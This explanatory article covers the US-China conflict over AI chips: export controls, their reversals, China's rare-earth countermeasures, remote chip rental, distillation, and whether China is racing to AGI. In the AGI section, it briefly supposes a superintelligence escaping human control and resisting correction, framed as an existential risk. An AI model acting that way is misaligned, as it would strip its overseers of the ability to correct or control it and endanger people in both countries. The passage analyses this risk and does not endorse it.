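# US-China Hostility over Technology and the Safe Development of Advanced AI

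## What is the technology conflict between the United States and China?

The technology conflict between the United States and China is a dispute over who may buy, make and use the most advanced computing technology, especially the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). It took its present form in October 2022, when the US government began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China and indicated that it would refuse most of them. The government has since changed its position on parts of the policy several times. Chinese companies have continued to release strong AI models. By late 2026, the two presidents were discussing AI safety with each other, while the restrictions remained in place.

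Nearly all of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so the dispute matters for AI safety, the work of preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of human control involving advanced AI.

### Why chips

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers. Computers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers using huge amounts of text and other data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Many thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do this arithmetic in parallel in a data center. This processing power is called compute. Running a finished model for users also takes compute.

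For at least a decade, AI models have improved fairly regularly with more compute and data, and researchers call the curves that describe this improvement scaling laws. Chris McGuire, who worked on China and technology in the Biden White House, said in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, that officials there were already betting on the scaling laws in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Some were certain the laws would hold. McGuire thought this was only a strong possibility, but he expected chip restrictions to be worthwhile either way.

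Chips are also the ingredient that one country can most easily keep from another. Research ideas spread through papers and through people who change jobs, and China has built up its electricity supply quickly. But the supply chain for the leading chips has very few companies in it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) manufactures them. TSMC's most complicated machines come from the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography equipment uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply much of the rest. According to McGuire, these five suppliers produce the vast majority of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. China makes its own AI chips, but it has no domestic supply chain of this quality.

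US rules can bind a factory in Taiwan because the US government claims authority over any chip made with American technology, and every advanced chip depends on that technology at some stage of production. In 2020, the first Trump administration used this authority to cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In 2022, the Biden administration extended its use to all of China, though only for certain types of chip.

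Taiwan is in an awkward position because Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory. In October 2022, the online analysis *US restricts GPU sales to China* reported that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 53% of the world's outsourced chips (those that one company designs and another manufactures) and all of Nvidia's GPUs. American AI companies rely on the same factories that Chinese companies have lost access to, so both governments have a stake in what happens there.

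### AGI, superintelligence and the idea of a decisive lead

Much of the alarm in the technology dispute between the United States and China comes from what AI might become. If AI were only a useful product, the dispute would resemble earlier ones over steel or telecoms equipment.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, whose answers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates have quickly moved earlier since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a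 few say it already exists.

In September 2026, the White House said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In official American usage, the term therefore now covers all AI, including chatbots, but the older, narrower meaning is the one that matters for the arguments about safety.

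The usual argument for why it matters who builds advanced AI first starts from AI that can do AI research. Such a system helps to build a successor that is better at AI research, which helps to build a still better one, and so on. A fast version of this process is called an intelligence explosion. If one country starts the process six months before the other and stays exactly six months ahead, the gap in their capabilities still grows, because each six months brings more progress than the last. At some point the leader might be able to use that gap to gain military dominance. Some analysts worry that very advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would undo the rival's nuclear deterrent, and the leader might then keep its advantage permanently.

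Every step of this argument has its doubters. According to Rendall and colleagues, sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and everyday use, all of which are slow. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to carry the leader's secrets abroad before the lead brings much advantage. The argument can still affect policy if people in power find it plausible, even if it is wrong. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

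Whoever builds such a system also has to control it. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. With present models, a failure of alignment is often a nuisance and sometimes a security incident. With a superintelligence, people might be unable to correct the failure. This is the main reason some researchers speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten both countries, regardless of which one had built it.

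### Competition, technology war and armed conflict

Competition, a race and a war are different things, and two countries can have one without the others, but discussions of the United States and China often use the words interchangeably.

Competition is the broadest term. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats military and economic advantage as the core of the AI rivalry and adds national prestige, which mattered a great deal in the Cold War space race. A country can compete for all three simply by doing better work. Race is a narrower term, for a competition in which each side speeds up because it expects large gains from being first. It is not settled that the present competition is a race in this sense. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

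In a technology war, governments try to hold back a rival's technology sector through non-military measures such as export bans, blacklists and supply cut-offs. The American chip restrictions are an example. Some commentators call it open hostility when each government openly makes weakening the other's technological capacity a policy aim, though this is still well short of fighting.

A technology war is also separate from a tariff dispute, and one can intensify while the other eases. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed to keep their trade truce and discussed tariff cuts on roughly $60 billion of goods. The United States had tightened its limits on AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

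US and Chinese forces have not fought each other since the Korean War. A chip ban does not make armed conflict inevitable, but it remains possible because of Taiwan and because both militaries want AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after Shenzhen that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

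### Chronology

- October 2022: The Biden administration requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- November 2022: The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls for a national programme to build AGI.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its reasoning model R1.
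- April 2025: The Trump administration blocks sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip that the Biden-era rules had allowed.
- July 2025: The administration reverses that decision.
- December 2025: It agrees to let Nvidia sell China the more advanced H200, the last of the year's three turns that McGuire lists for the Council on Foreign Relations.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, releases its model Kimi K3.
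- 24 September 2026: Xi visits the White House, a date that The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) confirms, and the talks lead to an agreement on an AI safety channel.
- 4 November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi hold their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen, and agree to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI.

### Where the two countries' AI stands in December 2026

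The strongest AI models available to the public are American. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and users reach it over the internet.

Claude Opus 5.5 led the composite test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published in late October, with 58 points, and Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model. A month after Moonshot released the weights, the model still trailed the leading closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*.

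Estimates of how many months Chinese AI models trail American ones vary widely. On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models, regardless of country, at four months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months. EconoTimes, however, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to match an earlier closed American model.

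Other reports have described the American lead as nearly gone. In April, Caixin Global (2026) cited a figure from Stanford University's AI Index that put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the lead, based on a ranking for one kind of coding. Harder tests that month showed a larger gap. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to take over completely. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that asked for a working attack on browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best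 American models did so in about 20.

A good part of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the tests measure and whether their questions are public. On 24 October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the new Kimi had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Three days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, with 60% of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are private, and Kimi scored 11 points below Astra. The new version also changed the mix of tasks, so private questions may not fully explain the difference. Still, most of the evidence fits a gap of three to nine months, wider on difficult private tests than on popular public ones.

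Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought a US lead of three to six months was too short to matter much, because countries may differ by more than that in how long they take to adopt AI in their economies and armed forces. McGuire replied that being ahead has value in itself, and that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months, which he hoped the restrictions might still produce.

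It is not obvious which of these worlds would be safer. CNAS wants the United States to extend its lead as far as it can, because it thinks near-equality with an uncooperative China would set off a race to the bottom. Rendall and colleagues think that trying to reach AGI first risks such a race, which could lead to war or loss of control. Both fear that rivals will cut corners, but they give opposite advice. The question is therefore whether the conflict between the United States and China makes the safe development of advanced AI more or less likely.

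## Why did commentators call it an era of open hostilities, and does the description fit?

The phrase comes from the comments on *US restricts GPU sales to China*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members were arguing about the dangers of advanced AI long before ChatGPT. In October 2022, soon after the Biden administration announced its chip rules, a sceptical reader wrote that anyone who thought limits on compute would reduce existential risk should explain how they would convince China that the rules were not just a ploy to cripple its advanced industry and military. The poster replied that China already knew this was the aim, that "We're entering an era of open hostilities", and that neither side would find this news. The poster added that the rules were not necessarily bad for existential risk and listed three reasons why slowing China might help, but was "definitely not 100%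 sold" on the idea.

The description was a passing remark based on a guess about motives. The author wrote the original post before the Commerce Department published its own account of the rules, and relied mostly on newspaper reports. Two months earlier, Congress had passed the CHIPS Act, which provided $52 billion for American chip manufacturing. From the two policies, the author inferred that Washington wanted a chip supply that China could not cut off, as part of a strategy of "economic decoupling from China in preparation for another Cold War". The second purpose, in the author's view, was to slow Chinese AI. Officials had described the measures to reporters in milder terms, saying that they covered only the most advanced chips and would not have a broad commercial impact on private Chinese businesses, but conceding that the rules could become more restrictive over time.

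Opinions on the forum hardened within days. The sceptical reader had cited CodeGeeX, a language model trained on Huawei chips, as a sign that China could already manage on its own. Another commenter pointed out that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made those chips and could no longer make them for China. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, read the first reports as describing a near-total ban and feared that the Chinese chip industry would collapse. He also warned that embargoes like this are "one-shot weapons", which work very well at first and then stop working. When he checked his prediction about a month later, the embargo was holding and Chinese chip companies were laying off staff, but he could find no sign of a large government rescue.

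Commentators outside the forum used stronger words, though they seem to have meant narrower things. The economics writer Noah Smith wrote in a newsletter headline that Biden was declaring economic war. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote that China and the USA were "Officially At Economic War", and his subtitle described the stakes as hundreds of billions of dollars a year in trade. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote of choking off China's access to the future of AI. He meant that the rules blocked four things at once: the best chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components from which China might build such machines itself. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thought the rules were too weak. He said the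 government was "just pretending" by offering licences, and that if it wanted to stop the sales it would simply stop them.

Patel wrote about money and Allen about one technology. The LessWrong comment was broader because it described the attitude of both governments, but Beijing showed little open hostility in October 2022. Gwern found no official Chinese response in the first days. A senior Chinese envoy then attacked the curbs in a call with the US secretary of state, but soon afterwards China's commerce ministry let American officials inspect Chinese technology companies to check how they were using American goods.

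### Four years of restrictions and retreats

Later events have given the phrase more support than its author had at the time. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo lists four large packages of American controls. The first was the October 2022 package. The second covered more technologies and changed the performance thresholds for chips. The third blacklisted companies across China's entire chip supply chain. The fourth, the AI Diffusion Framework, was meant to keep restricted chips out of Chinese hands anywhere in the world. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, but only a month after blocking the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By then, China was retaliating with export bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which Triolo expected to stop production lines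 at electric vehicle makers.

American officials have also been fairly frank about their aims, at least in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes two Axios journalists on their background conversations with Biden's senior officials. The journalists reported that, whatever those officials said in public, every move was meant "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The officials' successors say such things openly. *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a Brookings podcast, plays a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

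Other parts of the record do not fit the phrase well. The two governments reached a trade truce in 2025 and have kept it. The United States now permits some sales of Nvidia's H200, which Rendall and colleagues take as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and agreed to set up guardrails for AI.

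If open hostility means that each government openly aims to weaken the other's technology, the description fits the spring of 2025 best. Washington had just cut off China's access to even a deliberately weakened chip, and Beijing was withholding materials that American factories needed. The description has fit less well since then. American policy now mixes restriction with salesmanship, and China's mineral bans look more like a way to make Washington stop than an effort to hold back American technology. Chinese state media reject the description altogether. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) wrote that rivalry need not "harden into domination or permanent confrontation". This is weak evidence, because a state magazine could be expected to publish such a view in English four days after a summit.

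### Is China racing to AGI?

Much of the American case for treating China as an opponent in AI assumes that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of advanced AI, disputes this. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which circulated in 2025 and was published as a book chapter in 2026, he concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, and the only race to AGI he finds is mainly between American companies. Some people who warn about China also benefit from the warnings, through investment and lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes their lobbying in detail.

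Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI could at some point allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely, but he objects to American claims about what China is trying to do. Even if he is entirely right, the description from October 2022 could still fit, since two governments can try to weaken each other's industries without either of them racing to build superintelligence. But one of the main American justifications for the hostility would no longer hold.

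"Almost entirely" is probably too strong for race talk in general. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford*, reported on a Chinese academic who warned that falling behind in AI could cost China national power and even leverage over Taiwan. In February 2025, Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in the Communist Party's main newspaper. He also wrote of a transition from "weak" to "strong" AI, which is close to how Americans talk about AGI. Neither man's remarks are evidence of a state programme to build superintelligence first.

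The Gao quotation comes from ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. Much of the debate concerns translation. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", and an article in the party newspaper a couple of months later explained it in the second sense, as systems that can do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then included "AGI" in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described were for data centers with 1,024 GPUs, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

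Chinese company founders sounded much more like their American counterparts. "Our destination is AGI", said Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". But they had far less money. Alibaba, whose chief executive also named AGI as the ultimate goal, promised $52.4 billion for computing infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Believer emphasizes a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan, but that is $28 billion a year and covers robotics and new materials as well as AI models.

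The evidence about chips is the hardest to interpret. No Chinese company had a cluster of 100,000 chips in early 2025, and the Believer blames American export controls. The Skeptic answers that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had scattered them among small and often underused data centers. On this view, China lacked someone who believed in AGI enough to bring the chips together. Either explanation would account for the small clusters, and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would build if they could buy chips freely while the controls are in place.

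ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic wins the debate, particularly on government policy, but warns that this could change if the state or large investors began concentrating resources and also changed their tone. Ó hÉigeartaigh reached the same view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China written with the independent researcher Kristy Loke. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and they saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The government's main AI policy was "AI+", a campaign to get existing AI into factories, offices and public services.

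Parts of this case have weakened since. In March 2026, China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which includes a call to "explore pathways" towards AGI. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the milder translation no longer works. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Being AGI-pilled means believing that AI will surpass people at nearly all mental work within years, and spending accordingly. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and the plan's targets are mostly about putting AI to use.

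Qian also writes that American laboratories mostly expect to reach AGI by automating their own programming and research, while many leading Chinese scientists think that an AI must also learn by acting in the physical world, through robots. This approach is slower, but it suits a country with many factories and too few chips. Even so, Chinese companies are doing much of what the Americans are doing. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither used the American term, recursive self-improvement, although the institute called its system a "self-evolving closed loop". Qian concludes that official speeches and documents are a poor guide to how hard China is pursuing AGI. This is a problem for the two sides of the ChinaTalk debate, which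 both rely heavily on such sources.

By November 2026 some of the companies had become more explicit. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026) about Chinese views of superintelligence, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post's author has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese laboratories define AGI modestly, as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. It also describes DeepSeek as partially state-owned, which is at least a small move towards the concentration that ChinaTalk had said to watch for.

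The term "AGI" is used so loosely in China that Shanghai has an "AGI Bar". Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, suggests that anyone who asks how seriously China takes AGI should first say what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China, which seems right. Several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI in some sense. The government is backing AI very heavily as an industry and has begun to mention AGI as something to explore, but there is still no good public evidence that it has staked national policy on reaching superintelligence before the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) says that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", which it attributes to industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus.

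### How a description can help to produce what it describes

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing now, but they expect that it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. People who want the United States to win have also raised the possibility that China could start later. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on how different things could look "If and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". Aschenbrenner sees that possibility as a reason to build a lead early, while Rendall and colleagues see it as a reason not to provoke China. They disagree about whether China would mobilise anyway once AI became powerful enough, or whether American behaviour would make the difference.

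The worry about provocation is older than the chip rules. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one, and thought that the talk alone could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. For example, American officials might conclude that China is racing, restrict its chips and speed up their own companies. Chinese officials might then conclude from the restrictions that AI must be decisive and that Washington means to keep it from them, and put money into chips and AI laboratories. American officials would take that spending as proof that they were right. Triolo called the arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in The Cairo Review in 2025.

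Arguments about safety inside the United States also rely heavily on the belief about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says he often hears people argue that America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but that it can only do so if China does too, and China will not, so America cannot. He was struck by how many of them begin by saying that they are not China experts. If they are wrong about China, they may be giving up a slowdown that was available. An opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), however, said it is better "to slow down a bit", although an article is not a commitment by the government.

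Ó hÉigeartaigh expects superintelligence to keep sounding like fantasy to some of the people involved in US-China competition over AI until much later. They will still want their country to stay ahead in AI, as in any strategically important technology, and this will seem to justify at least some of the same actions as a belief in superintelligence would. The other side then has to guess the motive. In ChinaTalk's debate, for example, the Believer counts China's third national chip fund, worth $47 billion, as evidence of a race to AGI, and the Skeptic replies that ordinary economic or military reasons would explain it just as well.

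So far the prophecy has only partly come true. The restrictions gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. But if Qian is right, the chip shortage also pushed Chinese researchers towards robots and other approaches that depend less on compute, which is almost the opposite of what was prophesied. And some of the acceleration would have happened without American provocation, because a company that can automate its programming will want to, whatever it thinks about AGI or the United States.

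Misunderstanding could still account for much of the hostility. Asia Society warns that the two countries' different ideas of AGI may lead each to misread the other. When the head of DeepSeek says his company's goal is AGI, he may mean software that can do an office worker's job, while an official in Washington who already expects a race may think he is seeking permanent military dominance.

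## What do the technology restrictions forbid, and have they slowed China?

The first chip ban, which became public in September 2022, covered only sales. The US Commerce Department told Nvidia and its competitor AMD to stop supplying China with their best AI chips. Critics soon argued that this would help Chinese chip designers by sending them Nvidia's Chinese customers. Until then, the designers had needed income from large sales to develop chips as good as Nvidia's, but could not win those sales without such chips. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen accepted this reasoning but thought it considered only part of the policy. The rules of 7 October 2022 also restricted almost everything that Chinese companies would need to replace Nvidia.

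### The four chokepoints

The rules blocked four kinds of goods, which Allen calls chokepoints because American companies dominate the supply of each. They range from finished chips to the parts of chipmaking machines.

The October rules required a licence for any chip that could do at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The condition on exchange speed exempted games-console chips, which do a lot of arithmetic but work alone. Officials said they would refuse licences by default, so in practice this was a ban. It applied to Chinese companies whether or not they had military ties, because a narrower approach had already failed. In 2015, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, but shell companies bought the processors for them. China had a lot to lose from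 a full ban because American companies had designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centers, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*.

China could try to design its own chips. A modern chip has tens of billions of transistors per square inch, and engineers cannot lay these out without special software, which comes mainly from three companies based in the United States. The rules denied this software to Chinese companies designing high-end chips. A company that had already bought or pirated a copy could still produce a design, but it would then need a factory to make the chip. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory that manufactures a forbidden Chinese design breaks American law and risks losing its supply of machines. The rules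 barred foreign factories from making any chips at all for about 28 Chinese organisations on a US blacklist.

China's remaining option was to make chips at home. The industry ranks chip technology by node, a figure in nanometres (nm) that falls as the technology improves. The rules restricted American equipment for making processors at about 16 nm and below, with separate limits for memory chips. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, had only just begun mass-producing chips at 14 nm, eight years after Intel. The United States also blocked older equipment from going to the factory where SMIC did this. Washington had traditionally tried to stay two generations ahead of China in chips, but Allen thought it was now trying to push the Chinese industry backwards.

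Finally, China might build its own chipmaking machines, so the rules also restricted their components. Allen considered components the most durable of the four American advantages, since China would have to repeat seven decades of work by the American industry.

The rules also required US citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. This mattered because chipmaking machines need constant repair and adjustment, often by the manufacturer's own engineers. The Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The jobs of at least 43 senior executives at 16 Chinese chip companies were in question, according to press reports that gwern collected under *US restricts GPU sales to China*, although a later report found the ban narrower than people had feared.

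### Revisions and reversals

Nvidia got around the chip thresholds within weeks by offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the exchange speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Biren slowed their own designs in the same way, hoping TSMC would still manufacture them.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the October 2023 update as an effort to close such loopholes. The Commerce Department dropped the test of exchange speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. It also limited performance for a given chip area, so that companies could not divide a powerful chip into several smaller ones to get around the limits. The update banned the A800 and its successor, the H800. In December 2024, the department added limits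 on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and blacklisted about 140 more companies.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious. It would have sorted every country into tiers with different licence requirements, and controlled the export of some models' weights as well as chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. However, the government did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. For those 18 months, it was unclear which parts still applied, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

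The government also reversed its decisions on individual chips. The H20, which complied with the 2023 limits, has about a seventh of the processing power of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, but it reads its memory faster, so it is poor for training models but quite good for running them. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and later asked for 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In December, eight months after the H20 was blocked, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for a 25% share.

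Lutnick argued, much as critics had in September 2022, that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers. This argument had become more persuasive by 2025 because those chipmakers had survived.

### China's countermeasures

China's first responses were limited. In 2023, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company, and began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. The day after the United States blacklisted the 140 companies in December 2024, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers.

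Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets used in electric motors, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets containing them. The following month, Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets. Washington retaliated against China by stopping sales of chip-design software, then allowed them again in July as part of a truce. Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the same deal over magnets.

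That October, Beijing adopted the American method and claimed authority over goods from anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It also said it would review case by case any requests to buy rare earths for advanced chips or for AI with military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

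Allen's 2022 essay treats its four chokepoints, all American, as something the United States could use at will. Rare earths gave China a chokepoint of its own, which made at least some of the chip controls negotiable but did not end them. China also discouraged its companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed it again, which suggests that Beijing cared more about building a domestic chip industry than about maximizing compute in the short run.

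### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also avoid the controls without smuggling, by renting Nvidia chips in a data center in another country and using them over the internet. The New York Times reported that the firm Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

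The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said in a press release that remote computing should not be a way to evade existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Unusually, it also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Renting out a chip does not clearly count as exporting it, so the new rule attaches the condition to the chip itself. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or fewer if the chips are newer and more powerful, which is less than 1% of a large American cluster. The limit applies to networked data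 centers as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large Chinese customer's computing among several of them. It also applies when an operator buys chips for one purpose and later lets a Chinese company use them.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

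Some data centers in Asia have already approached American clients to replace their Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Lower Chinese demand might explain part of the drop, but AI companies' shares were also falling that month, so the drop is weak evidence by itself.

Congress may go further. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is about tracking where exported chips end up, and the Match Act is about getting allies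 such as the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the bills needed to join the package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). They are not yet law. The H200 would still be available case by case, so the bills would not restore the near-total ban of October 2022.

### Distillation

Developers can also save compute by learning from a model that someone else has already trained. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers use the results to train a "student" model, which is usually smaller. The teacher has to answer a difficult question only once, and developers can then reuse the answer in training as often as they like.

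AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe distillation. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

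Distillation is legal and common around the world, although OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. The American complaint is about scale. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of industrial-scale distillation since late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's commerce ministry replied that everyone distils, including American companies, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

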